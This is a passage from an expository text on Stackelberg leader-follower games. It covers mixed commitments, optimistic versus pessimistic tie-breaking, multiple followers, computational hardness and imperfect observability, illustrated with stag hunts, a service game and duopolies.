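The same trick fails in Game 2, because any weight on B makes r the only best reply. Even if the leader commits to T for certain, the follower is indifferent between l and r. The optimistic value is still 9, but the most the leader can guarantee is 5, by committing to B. This enforces (B, r), the game's only strict equilibrium, although (T, l) is better for both players. So even when both players agree on which equilibrium is best, the leader may be unable to enforce it if its commitment leaves the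 follower indifferent. A follower who suspects that the leader might play B by mistake has a reason to choose r in Game 2 and l in Game 1.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the general result, as does an earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004). If the follower may break ties in any way, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs fill an interval from the pessimistic value to the optimistic one. In Game 2 the interval is 5 to 9. For example, if the follower plans to answer T with l two-thirds of the time, the leader commits to T and expects 6. If the follower plans to answer with l only a third of the time, T is worth 3, so the leader commits to B and gets 5. In Game 1 the interval is the single number 9. If the follower planned to answer T with r, the leader would always want to put slightly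 less weight on B and would have no best commitment, so this plan can't be part of an equilibrium.

The theorem also shows that the lower end of this interval is at least as high as the leader's lowest Nash equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous-move game, and the upper end is at least as high as the leader's highest. In both games, the leader's Nash payoffs with simultaneous moves run from 5 to 9, because T remains a best reply as long as the follower chooses l at least five-ninths of the time. Moving first therefore rules out the lower payoffs in Game 1 and leaves the range unchanged in Game 2.

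The upper end is also at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of strategies at random and privately tells each player which one to play, and neither gains by ignoring the advice. The couple who disagreed about the opera and the fight could let a coin decide where they both go, which gives each an average of 1.5, whereas the partner who prefers the opera gets 2 by committing to it.

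In a generic game the two ends of the interval are equal, so the leader has a single value, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash or correlated equilibrium. The follower can still be indifferent when the leader mixes, but the leader can break any such tie in its own favour by shifting its probabilities slightly, as in Game 1. Game 2 is exceptional because the follower gets exactly 9 from both columns in row T. If r gave the follower 8.99 there, the leader could commit to T and be sure of 9. If r gave 9.01, the follower would choose r whatever the leader did, and the leader could get no more than 5. The ends of the interval are thus the leader's payoffs in games almost identical to Game 2, and an observer who can't measure the follower's payoffs that precisely can't tell which of them to expect.

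A more extreme case is a follower who is indifferent among all outcomes. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives an example in which the follower gets 1 in every cell, and the leader gets −1 or 2 in one row and −2 or 0 in the other. No commitment gives the follower a reason to prefer one column to the other, so the optimistic value is 2 and the pessimistic value is −1.

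Leading can't hurt if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Suppose the leader commits to its part of its favourite Nash equilibrium. Each pure strategy that the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best reply, and the leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over these replies, so at least one of them gives the leader that payoff or more. The leader must be able to commit to a mixed strategy, though. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that nobody should visibly commit to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but committing to play each move a third of the time does no harm.

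Leading doesn't help in Rock-Paper-Scissors. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that in two-player zero-sum games, a player who can commit to a mixed strategy gets the same expected payoff from leading as from moving simultaneously.

### Creating an outcome that is not an equilibrium

Besides letting the leader choose among the equilibria of the original game, commitment can lead to outcomes that the players could not sustain without it. For example, a firm decides whether to provide good or poor service, and a customer decides whether to buy. The firm's payoff is listed first.

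| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Poor** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they choose simultaneously, the firm gets 1 more from poor service than from good service, whatever the customer does. The customer expects poor service and stays away, and each gets 1. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict.

If the firm commits to good service, the customer buys and each gets 2. The firm can do better by committing to good service with some probability g below 1. The customer gets 2g from buying and 1 from staying away, and so buys if g is above 1/2. The firm then gets 2g + 3(1 − g), or 3 − g, so it wants g to be as low as possible while the customer still buys. At g = 1/2 the customer is indifferent. If the customer buys anyway, the firm gets 5/2 and the customer gets 1.

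Leadership raises the firm's payoff from 1 to 2.5 and leaves the customer's payoff at its Nash equilibrium level. The total rises from 2 to 3.5, but it would have been 4 if the firm could commit only to pure strategies. Mixing lets the firm take back everything the customer would have gained from a pure commitment.

In this outcome the firm is not playing a best reply, because once the customer has decided to buy, the firm would rather provide poor service every time and get 3. The commitment therefore has to hold the firm back as well as convince the customer, whereas a commitment that enforces an equilibrium only has to convince the customer.

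Conitzer, writing about a game with almost the same payoffs, points out that committing to a mixture differs from choosing a commitment at random. Suppose the firm tosses a coin each morning to choose between good and poor service, and the customer sees how it lands. The customer buys on good days and stays away on poor ones, so the firm gets 2 or 1, an average of 1.5. Committing to good service outright would give it 2. A mixture can give the firm more than that only if the customer knows the odds and has to decide before knowing the result.

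The follower can lose when the leader commits. In Conitzer's version, the follower gets 1 in the simultaneous equilibrium but only 1/2 when the leader makes its best mixed commitment, while the leader's payoff rises from 1 to 5/2. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that in generic games with two strategies each, the follower can end up worse off than in every Nash equilibrium only if one of the leader's strategies is worse than the other whatever the follower does. Good is such a strategy, and the leader would never use it without commitment. In any game, the follower still gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a leader trying to hurt it.

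Followers can also gain. In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two travellers each claim a sum from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each gets that sum. Otherwise the traveller with the lower claim gets that claim plus 2, and the other gets the lower claim minus 2. Whenever one traveller claims more than 2, the other does best by claiming 1 less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that a leader does best by committing to claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability 1/3 each. The follower replies with 99, and each gets 98⅓ on average. They note that these high claims are also much closer than the Nash equilibrium to what people do in experiments with the game.

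An additional strategy can never hurt a leader, who can ignore it, but Leonardos and Melolidakis observe that it can lower a player's Nash equilibrium payoff. In the service game, if the firm could not provide poor service, the customer would buy and the firm would get 2. The option of poor service lowers the firm's payoff to 1 if the players move simultaneously, and raises it to 5/2 if the firm leads.

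Stackelberg's leader also reaches an outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, though without mixing. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, the leader could commit to 4 units and enforce the simultaneous equilibrium, which pays each firm 16. It prefers to commit to 6 units, which earns it 18 and leaves the follower with 9.

The firms' joint profit falls from 32 to 27, further below the 36 they could earn by producing 6 units between them. Buyers benefit because they get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 at a price of 4. The sum of profits and buyers' gains rises from 64 to 67.5, so whether the result is more efficient depends on whether we count the buyers.

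Randomising its output wouldn't help the leader in a duopoly. The follower's best reply depends only on the leader's average output, and for any given average the leader earns most by producing that amount for certain.

In a finite generic game, by contrast, a leader must mix to do better than in every Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, then that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If another row gave the leader more against that reply, the leader could gain by moving a little probability to it, because the follower's best reply to a pure strategy is unique in a generic game and remains the only best reply after a small enough change. The pure commitment would then not be the best one.

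This argument does not apply to the duopoly because the follower can adjust its output continuously as the leader's output changes. In a finite game, the follower's reply to a pure commitment stays the same under small changes to that commitment, then jumps. So in a finite generic game, either the leader's best commitment enforces a strict equilibrium, or the leader creates a new outcome by mixing.

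### Computing the best commitment

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a fast way to find the leader's best mixed commitment. For each of the follower's pure strategies, the leader computes the most it could get from a commitment that makes that strategy a best reply. It then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff.

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the probabilities of the leader's rows. Let a(i, j) be the leader's payoff in row i and column j, and b(i, j) the follower's. For a given column j, the leader solves this problem:

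- Maximise the sum over rows i of xᵢ · a(i, j).
- For every other column k, the sum over rows i of xᵢ · (b(i, j) − b(i, k)) must be at least 0, so that the follower gets at least as much from j as from k.
- The probabilities are not negative and add up to 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the conditions use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve even large linear programs quickly. For some columns, no mixture satisfies the conditions, so the leader skips them.

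In the service game, the firm solves two programs. To induce Buy, it maximises 2g + 3(1 − g) subject to 2g ≥ 1, which gives g = 1/2 and a payoff of 5/2. To induce Don't buy, it maximises 1 − g subject to 2g ≤ 1, which gives g = 0 and a payoff of 1. The best commitment is therefore g = 1/2.

The conditions use "at least", so they allow ties, and the method follows the optimistic rule. A leader who wants a guarantee must leave out columns that no commitment can make the only best reply. In Game 2 this removes l and leaves r, with a value of 5. If two columns always give the follower equal payoffs, the leader must count whichever is worse for the leader.

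Conitzer compares this with searching through possible mixtures. With ten strategies and probabilities in steps of one per cent, there are about four trillion mixtures to try, and the best one might still not be among them. The linear programs find it exactly, and only one is needed for each of the follower's strategies.

Finding Nash equilibria is much harder in general. Deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given number is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. A leader looking for an equilibrium to enforce doesn't face this difficulty, because strict equilibria are all in pure strategies and the leader can find them by comparing each cell with the others in its row and column.

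*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) combines the separate programs into one. The leader commits to a lottery over pairs of strategies, draws a pair, tells the follower which column to play, and plays the row itself. The only condition is that the follower must never gain by ignoring the advice. A correlated equilibrium must also meet a matching condition for the leader. Dropping that condition can't lower the leader's highest possible payoff, so the best lottery to commit to gives the leader at least as much as the best correlated equilibrium.

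The leader doesn't need to vary its advice, either. Suppose its best lottery sometimes recommends one column and sometimes another. One of these recommendations gives the leader an average payoff at least as high as the other does. The leader can always make that recommendation, choosing its rows with the same odds as it did when giving that advice before, and the follower still has no reason to deviate. Advice that never changes carries no information, so the leader has in effect committed to an ordinary mixed strategy. This argument fails with several followers, because the leader may want to use its advice to coordinate them.

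### Relying on favourable ties

At the firm's best commitment in the service game, the customer is indifferent between buying, which gives the firm 5/2, and not buying, which gives it 1/2. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call the leader's best commitment under the optimistic rule unstable if, as here, the follower has another best reply that gives the leader strictly less. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the best commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

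For each column, the proof considers the region of leader mixtures to which that column is a best reply. This region has flat sides, and when the leader has two rows, it is a range of probabilities. While the follower plays that column, the leader's payoff is a weighted sum of the leader's probabilities, so it is highest at a corner of the region. Some corners are pure strategies. Any other corner lies on the border with another column's region, where the follower is indifferent between the two columns.

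At such a corner, the leader's payoffs from the two columns are weighted sums of different random numbers, so they are equal with probability zero, and one column is worse for the leader. A generic game has no ties at the pure corners, because a tie there would require two equal payoffs in the same row of the follower's table.

Bulinski and colleagues also prove the result for any fixed follower payoffs, with only the leader's drawn at random. A best commitment that is mixed is still unstable, but a pure one may also be unstable if the follower's payoffs happen to tie in that row. The result requires the leader's payoffs to be independent of the follower's. In a zero-sum game, for example, all of the follower's best replies give the leader the same payoff, so the leader's best mixture is always stable.

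It is not rare for the leader's best commitment to be a mixed strategy. In the simplest example that Bulinski and colleagues discuss, each player has two strategies, and the follower gets 1 for matching the leader and 0 otherwise. If the leader's four payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its best commitment is to play each strategy with probability 1/2 in about 40 per cent of games (19/48).

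How much the leader loses when an indifferent follower picks the wrong reply varies from game to game. In the traveller's dilemma, the leader's best mixture leaves the follower indifferent between claiming 99, 98 and 97. The leader gets 98⅓ if the follower claims 99 and 95⅔ if the follower claims 97, a loss of less than 3 per cent. In the service game, the firm loses four-fifths of its payoff. Bulinski and colleagues show that tiny losses are unlikely when the leader's payoffs vary widely. If these payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and a wrong reply lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends only on the number of strategies.

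This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir, who showed that in a generic game the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value without any help from the follower. For example, the firm can commit to good service 51 per cent of the time, which makes buying the customer's only best reply and gives the firm 2.49. The new theorem adds that the firm should not use the exact optimum that the linear programs recommend, because at that point the customer is indifferent and the firm depends on the customer choosing to buy.

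The firm also has to decide how far to back away. At 51 per cent the customer gains only 0.02 by buying, so a slight dislike of the firm or a small error about the odds would be enough to keep the customer away, and the firm would get 0.49. At 55 per cent the customer gains 0.1 and the firm gets 2.45. It seems well worth it for the firm to give up 0.05 of its payoff to protect itself against a loss of about 2. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that build in such a margin. One method assumes that the follower may choose any reply within a set distance of the best one, and will pick whichever is worst for the leader.

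The firm's most cautious option is to commit to good service with certainty. It then gets 2, and the customer would lose 1 by staying away. When a leader enforces a strict equilibrium, the follower would also lose by deviating, so the leader has this margin without giving up any payoff.

The leader cannot always break a tie by shifting the odds. Airports have used these models to randomize where they place checkpoints and patrols. The defender is the leader, and the attacker picks a target after watching the patrols. The best patrol plan is usually mixed and often leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets. The optimistic rule assumes that the attacker chooses the one the defender would prefer. Bulinski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when guard scheduling is constrained, the defender may be unable to make that target the attacker's only best choice by adjusting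 the plan slightly. In that case, the optimistic value is higher than the payoff the defender can guarantee.

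## One leader and several followers

Suppose it now takes three hunters to catch the stag. Artemis chooses first. Calliope and a third hunter, Orion, see her choice and then choose at the same time. If all three hunt the stag, each gets 9. If anyone hunts hares, those who hunted the stag get nothing. A hare hunter gets 8 if someone else is hunting the stag and 7 if nobody is.

All three hunting the stag is a strict equilibrium, so with one follower Artemis could enforce it by committing to hunt the stag. With two followers, her commitment leaves Calliope and Orion in a stag hunt of their own, because each can still doubt that the other will join her. If both join her, each gets 9, and either would drop to 8 by switching alone. If both hunt hares, each gets 8, and either would drop to 0 by switching alone. So if Artemis commits to the stag, she gets 9 or 0, depending on which equilibrium they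 play. The most she can be sure of is 7, by hunting hares, which is also what she gets in the bad equilibrium without a leader.

### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

Write x for the leader's commitment and y for the followers' strategies taken together. Once the leader has committed to x, the followers play a game among themselves, and E(x) is the set of its Nash equilibria. Let u(x, y) be the leader's payoff. The optimistic and pessimistic rules now apply to the followers' equilibria instead of one follower's best replies. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, write the leader's two problems in this form:

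- Optimistic value = sup over x of [max over y in E(x) of u(x, y)]
- Pessimistic value = sup over x of [min over y in E(x) of u(x, y)]

"Sup" is short for supremum, the highest value the leader can reach or get arbitrarily close to. An optimistic leader in effect chooses the followers' equilibrium as well as its own strategy, while a pessimistic leader chooses only its own strategy and assumes the followers will play whichever equilibrium is worst for the leader.

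The earlier two-player stag hunt shows the difference if we add a landowner who wants the stag off her land. The hunters are Calliope and Orion, and the landowner moves first. Under action A she leaves the hunters to themselves. Under action B she hires a keeper to help anyone who goes after the stag alone, which raises that hunter's payoff from 0 to 7.5. She gets 10 if both hunt the stag and 0 otherwise, minus 2 if she hires the keeper. The table gives the hunters' payoffs, with Calliope's first.

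| | A: Orion plays Stag | A: Orion plays Hare | B: Orion plays Stag | B: Orion plays Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calliope: Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 | 9, 9 | 7.5, 8 |
| **Calliope: Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 | 8, 7.5 | 7, 7 |

Under A, the hunters may both hunt the stag, which gives the landowner 10, or both hunt hares, which gives her 0. Under B, Stag is better than Hare whatever the other hunter does (9 against 8, or 7.5 against 7), so both hunt the stag and she gets 8. An optimistic landowner picks A and risks getting 0, while a pessimistic one picks B.

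A is better than B only if Calliope and Orion would both hunt the stag more than 80 per cent of the time under A. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, pairs who couldn't talk managed this only 5.5 per cent of the time, and at that rate A would give the landowner 0.55 on average.

She can do slightly better than B by mixing. Suppose she hires the keeper with probability b, and the hunters know b but not whether she has hired him. A lone stag hunter then expects 7.5b, which is more than the 7 from hares if b is above 14/15. The landowner expects 10 − 2b, or just under 8.13 when b is just above 14/15. If she trusts the hunters to play the risk-dominant equilibrium, she needs only b above 0.8, because a hunter who deviates alone from (Hare, Hare) then loses less than the 1 lost by deviating alone from (Stag, Stag). She then expects almost 8.4, about 0.27 more than before.

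With one follower, the optimistic and pessimistic values differ only in exceptional games, because a small shift in the leader's probabilities breaks the follower's tie. In this example the values are 10 and 8.13, and they would still differ if we changed all the payoffs slightly. Under A, it is a strict equilibrium for both followers to hunt hares, so a small shift in the landowner's probabilities doesn't remove it.

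Optimism is also harder to justify with several followers. Li and colleagues point out that a single follower is indifferent among its best replies, so it might as well do the leader a favour. Several followers usually care which of their equilibria they play. In Li and colleagues' example, the leader's payoff is minus the sum of the two followers' payoffs. Each follower chooses 0 or 1, and both get nothing unless they match. The leader's action determines what they get if they do:

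| | Both choose 0 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 2 each | 3 each |
| **Leader's second action** | 1 each | 100 each |

The optimist compares its best cases, −4 and −2, and picks the second action. But the followers then face a Hi-Lo game, in which virtually everyone chooses the better option, so they get 100 each and the leader gets −200. The pessimist compares its worst cases, −6 and −200, and picks the first action.

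Some theorists narrow the set E(x) by ruling out replies that would not last. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) admits only follower equilibria that are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few members of a population who switched strategies would do worse than the rest. Several equilibria may pass this test, so the paper keeps both an optimistic and a pessimistic version. In the stag hunt, the test removes the mixed equilibrium but keeps both pure ones, so it does not make the landowner's choice easier.

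### A leader against a team

Part of the two-player theory holds for any number of followers. If the leader commits to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the other players' strategies are still an equilibrium among themselves. The optimistic value is therefore at least as high as the leader's best Nash payoff.

With several followers, the pessimistic value can fall below the leader's lowest Nash payoff. This cannot happen with one follower, but von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. In their example, an adversary playing against a team is worse off leading, because its commitment helps the team members coordinate.

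A small game of this kind has one guard and two smugglers. The smugglers need each other to carry a load across one of two bridges, and the guard can watch only one bridge. If the smugglers meet at the unwatched bridge, each gets 1 and the guard loses 1. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

Suppose first that all three choose at the same time, and that the smugglers go to the north bridge with probabilities p and q. The guard loses pq on average by watching the south bridge and (1 − p)(1 − q) by watching the north bridge. The product of these two losses is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller loss is at most 1/4. The guard therefore never loses more than 1/4 in equilibrium, and it loses exactly 1/4 when all three choose each bridge with probability 1/2.

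Now suppose the guard commits first. If it commits to tossing a coin, the smugglers know the odds but not how the coin will land. It is then an equilibrium for both to go north, or for both to go south, and either way they get across half the time. If the guard favours one bridge, the smugglers can both go to the other and succeed more than half the time. The best the guard can guarantee is a loss of 1/2, which is twice its worst equilibrium loss when everyone moves simultaneously.

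If the smugglers plan to meet at the north bridge and the guard anticipates this, the guard can go there. The smugglers therefore have to be unpredictable, but because they randomise separately, they often end up at different bridges. Once the guard has committed, it can't react to what it expects, so the smugglers can agree on a bridge.

Under the optimistic rule, the guard always watches the north bridge and assumes that both smugglers will go there. Both going north is an equilibrium because neither smuggler gains by going south alone, and the guard loses nothing. But this outcome depends on the smugglers not switching to the south bridge together, even though they want the same thing and know that bridge is unguarded.

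### Leaving the followers one equilibrium

A leader enforces an outcome by making a commitment that leaves the followers' game with only one equilibrium. The optimistic and pessimistic rules then give the commitment the same value. Several conditions on the followers' game are sufficient for a unique equilibrium.

The simplest is dominance. If each follower has a strategy that is better than all its others whatever the other followers do, each will play it, as both hunters do under B. Each hunter needs to know only their own payoffs. Dominance can also work in steps. Suppose the landowner offers the keeper to Calliope alone. Stag is then Calliope's best choice whatever Orion does, and if Orion realises this, he hunts the stag too. This may cost the landowner less, but it works only if Orion knows Calliope's payoffs and trusts her to act on them.

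Two further conditions apply when followers choose quantities, such as output or effort, and try to minimise costs. Let V(y) be the list of the followers' marginal costs, meaning how fast each follower's cost rises as that follower increases its own quantity. The game is strongly monotone if, for some positive number μ and any two combinations of choices y and y′,

(V(y′) − V(y)) · (y′ − y) ≥ μ |y′ − y|².

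The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Roughly, the condition means that each follower's own choice affects its marginal cost more than the other followers' choices do. Such a game can't have two equilibria if each follower's cost is a convex function of its own choice. If y and y′ were both equilibria, no follower could cut its cost by moving from y towards y′, so V(y) · (y′ − y) ≥ 0. For the same reason, V(y′) · (y − y′) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (V(y′) − V(y)) · (y′ − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition unless y and y′ are the same.

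The earlier duopoly with a second follower added meets this condition with μ = 1. The price is 12 minus total output, so if the leader produces L, each follower's only equilibrium output is (12 − L)/3. The leader then earns L(12 − L)/3, which reaches its maximum of 12 at L = 6. If the three firms chose at the same time, each would produce 3 units and earn 9. Because the followers have only one equilibrium for each L, the leader can secure 12 without any assumption about which equilibrium they will choose.

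The other condition concerns a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a follower's cost whenever that follower alone changes its choice. If the potential is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl, the followers have exactly one equilibrium, at the potential's lowest point. Traffic models often have a potential of this kind, which helps a manager who routes some of the traffic predict what the other drivers will do.

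Strong monotonicity never holds in a finite game with mixed strategies. A player's expected payoff from each pure strategy depends only on what the others do, so if only one player changes its mixed strategy, the left-hand side of the condition is zero. In games like the stag hunt, a leader therefore has to rely on dominance or something similar.

A leader can be worse off when her followers are better informed. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, study a leader with a team of followers and find that the efficient outcome is the only rationalizable one if the followers' information is imprecise enough. An outcome is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of strategies that are never best replies. Having only one such outcome is a stronger requirement than having only one equilibrium. If the followers are well informed, the leader may fail to coordinate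 them, or may even choose an inefficient action herself.

### Computing the best commitment with several followers

With one follower, the time needed to compute the leader's best commitment grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table. With several followers, how fast it grows depends on which rule the leader adopts and on whether the followers use mixed strategies.

*Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, by Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, shows that the optimistic problem is still easy when the followers play only pure strategies. The leader goes through every combination of the followers' strategies and solves one linear program for each, with constraints ensuring that no follower gains by switching alone. Two followers with ten strategies each require 100 programs.

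If the followers are restricted to pure strategies, their game may have no equilibrium. When there are many strategies and the payoffs are drawn at random, about 63 per cent of games have a pure equilibrium. But each of the leader's pure strategies gives the followers a different game, so if the leader has ten, the chance that none of the resulting games has a pure equilibrium is only about 1 in 20,000.

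The pessimistic problem is NP-hard with only two followers, as Coniglio and colleagues first proved in *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* (2017). A pessimistic leader has to check that a commitment allows the equilibrium it wants and also consider every other equilibrium the commitment allows. In the games they use for the proof, the leader can allow any subset of the followers' potential equilibria by choosing the right mixed strategy. With 20 potential equilibria, there are more than a million subsets.

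The proof shows that a fast method for the leader's problem would also find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, a problem already known to be hard. In the game, each point is a strategy for all three players. The followers can settle on a point if the leader plays it with at least a certain small probability. The leader then gets 1 if its own draw is a different point with no link to theirs, 0 if it is the same point, and a heavy loss if it is a linked point. The leader does best by dividing its probability evenly among points with no links between them, and using J such points guarantees it (J − 1)/J. Deciding whether the leader can guarantee this much therefore also decides whether the network has J points with no two linked.

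Suppose there are three or more followers and the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then, for any constant c < 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within c of the leader's best, unless P = NP.

If followers can mix, both problems are hard, even with two followers. Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues prove this in *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria* for a leader who has only one action, so the difficulty in this case comes entirely from finding out what the followers might do. In their proof, the followers' game always has one equilibrium that gives the leader almost nothing. It has a better one for the leader only if a certain logical formula can be made true, and checking that is a standard hard problem.

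| How the followers reply | Optimistic problem | Pessimistic problem |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | Easy | Easy |
| Two followers, pure equilibrium | Easy | NP-hard |
| Three or more followers, pure equilibrium | Easy | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Two or more followers, mixed equilibrium | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, even to approximate |

The table assumes an explicit list of the payoffs for every combination of strategies, and this list grows very quickly with the number of followers.

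The problem becomes easier if the followers don't affect each other. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, describe a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church while two gangs each choose a target. Each gang cares only about where the guard is, so it doesn't need to coordinate with the other, and it has more than one best reply only when it is indifferent between targets. Both problems are easy for any fixed number of gangs but hard if the number can grow. Facing one gang of unknown type is mathematically the same problem as facing several independent gangs.

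Basilico and colleagues also note that the optimistic problem is easy if a mediator guides the followers to a correlated equilibrium.

Even a leader with unlimited computing power may be unable to find a best pessimistic commitment, because one may not exist. The landowner can get as close to 8.13 as she likes by hiring the keeper with a probability just above 14/15. At exactly 14/15 the hare equilibrium comes back, and in the worst case she pays the keeper and gets nothing for it. An earlier version of Coniglio and colleagues' paper, *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018), has a similar game. If the leader plays its second action with a probability ρ below 1/2, it is guaranteed 5 + 5ρ. At ρ = 1/2, the followers gain a second equilibrium that gives the leader 1. The pessimistic value is 7.5, but no commitment guarantees it.

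The optimist doesn't have this problem in finite games. If the leader's commitments and the followers' equilibria both converge, the followers' limit is an equilibrium of the game that the leader's limit creates, a property called upper semicontinuity. New equilibria can also appear at the limit, which is bad for the pessimist but not for the optimist. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (2026) applies upper semicontinuity to both kinds of leader when followers judge outcomes by several criteria at once.

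A pessimist can settle for a commitment within a chosen distance of the value, and Coniglio and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one, though it can take a very long time on large games. An optimist can't always protect itself by adjusting its commitment slightly. In one of Coniglio and colleagues' games, the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and committing to the first action gives it 1 if the followers play the equilibrium it prefers. For one choice of the game's parameter, the same commitment gives it only 0.0002 if they play their other equilibrium. Shifting even a little probability to the second action removes the good equilibrium and leaves the bad one. The pessimist commits to the second action and gets 0.04, 200 times what the optimist gets in the bad equilibrium.

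### Approximate equilibria and selection rules

Real followers may stop adjusting when they are close to an equilibrium, which can lower the payoff a leader can guarantee. In a game from Li and colleagues, written here in simplified notation, the leader first chooses a number a. Two followers then choose efforts s and t, each from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Each follower gets s × t, and the leader gets 4a − a² − 2a × s × t.

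The followers' only equilibrium is for both to make no effort. If either makes any effort, the other gains by working a little harder, because effort must be less than 1. A leader who relies on this equilibrium chooses a = 2 and expects a payoff of 4. But if both followers choose an effort of 0.99, each gets about 0.98, and neither could gain as much as 0.01 by changing alone. They would probably stay there, and the leader would get 0.08.

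Li and colleagues therefore define a robust leader, who prepares for the worst outcome in which no follower could gain more than a small amount ε by switching alone, and they let ε shrink towards zero. In this example, the robust leader's value is 1, while the pessimistic value is 4. A leader can be unsafe even when the followers have only one equilibrium, if the followers have other outcomes that are nearly as stable and much better for them.

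Most of their paper concerns games that unfold over time with random shocks. They replace the followers with a single imaginary opponent, who chooses the followers' actions to hurt the leader but is penalized when those actions stray from equilibrium. As the penalty grows, the leader's value in this two-player game rises towards the robust value. How to solve the two-player game in general remains open.

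Many practical methods assume that the followers have only one equilibrium. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, assume a strongly monotone game among k followers. Their algorithm alternates between moving the followers towards their equilibrium and improving the leader's choice. It uses only first derivatives, whereas earlier methods for several followers needed second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in large problems. The number of steps is at most of order k²/ε^(6+α), where ε is the permitted error and α is an arbitrarily small positive number. Doubling the number of followers multiplies this limit by 4, and halving the error multiplies it by slightly more than 64. The algorithm finds a point where small changes no longer help the leader, which may not be the best commitment overall.

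Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, give an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. Whatever the leader commits to, the two followers have a line of equilibria. The leader observes their reply, adjusts its choice, and repeats. If the followers keep moving along the line, the leader's choice never settles.

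Their remedy is for the leader to add a small incentive to the followers' costs and gradually reduce it to zero. Suppose two people contribute efforts x₁ and x₂ to a task that needs a total effort of 1, and each person's cost is ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1)². Any split that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium. If the leader adds ½βx₁² to the first person's cost and ½βx₂² to the second's, where β is a small positive number, the only equilibrium is for each to contribute 1/(2 + β), which approaches an equal split as β shrinks. If the leader wants the first person to do more, it can make the second person's extra term three times as large, and the split then approaches ¾ and ¼ as both extra terms shrink to zero.

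Cianchi and colleagues tested the method in simulations of an energy community, where a manager leads and the members trade electricity with each other. The leader doesn't need to know the followers' costs, because it can learn from their replies. But the method assumes that the followers' game is monotone, meaning it meets the strong monotonicity condition with μ = 0. The equilibria then form a connected set, and a small incentive can move the followers within it. The stag hunt's two pure equilibria, however, are far apart. If only one hunter leaves (Hare, Hare), that hunter loses 7, so the landowner has to make up almost all of that loss before the hunters have any reason to move.

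## Whether the commitment is seen and believed, and who gets to lead

Under the rules in the previous sections, leaders moved first, followers saw exactly what they had done, and no leader could take a move back. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the point that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side learns of it reliably. If either condition fails, a leader aiming for an equilibrium of the original game usually loses less than one aiming for something else.

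### When the follower may misread the move

Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) asks whether moving first still helps if the follower's view of the move is slightly imperfect. Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016) works through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses S (Stackelberg) or C (Cournot). The leader's payoff is listed first in each pair.

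| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does. If they choose simultaneously, the leader therefore plays C, the follower also plays C, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move, the leader commits to S, the follower replies with S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The leader can then no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. A follower who expects S treats a C signal as an error and plays S whatever signal she gets, so the leader can play C and get 6. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays C and the follower plays C whatever the signal, so both get 4 again.

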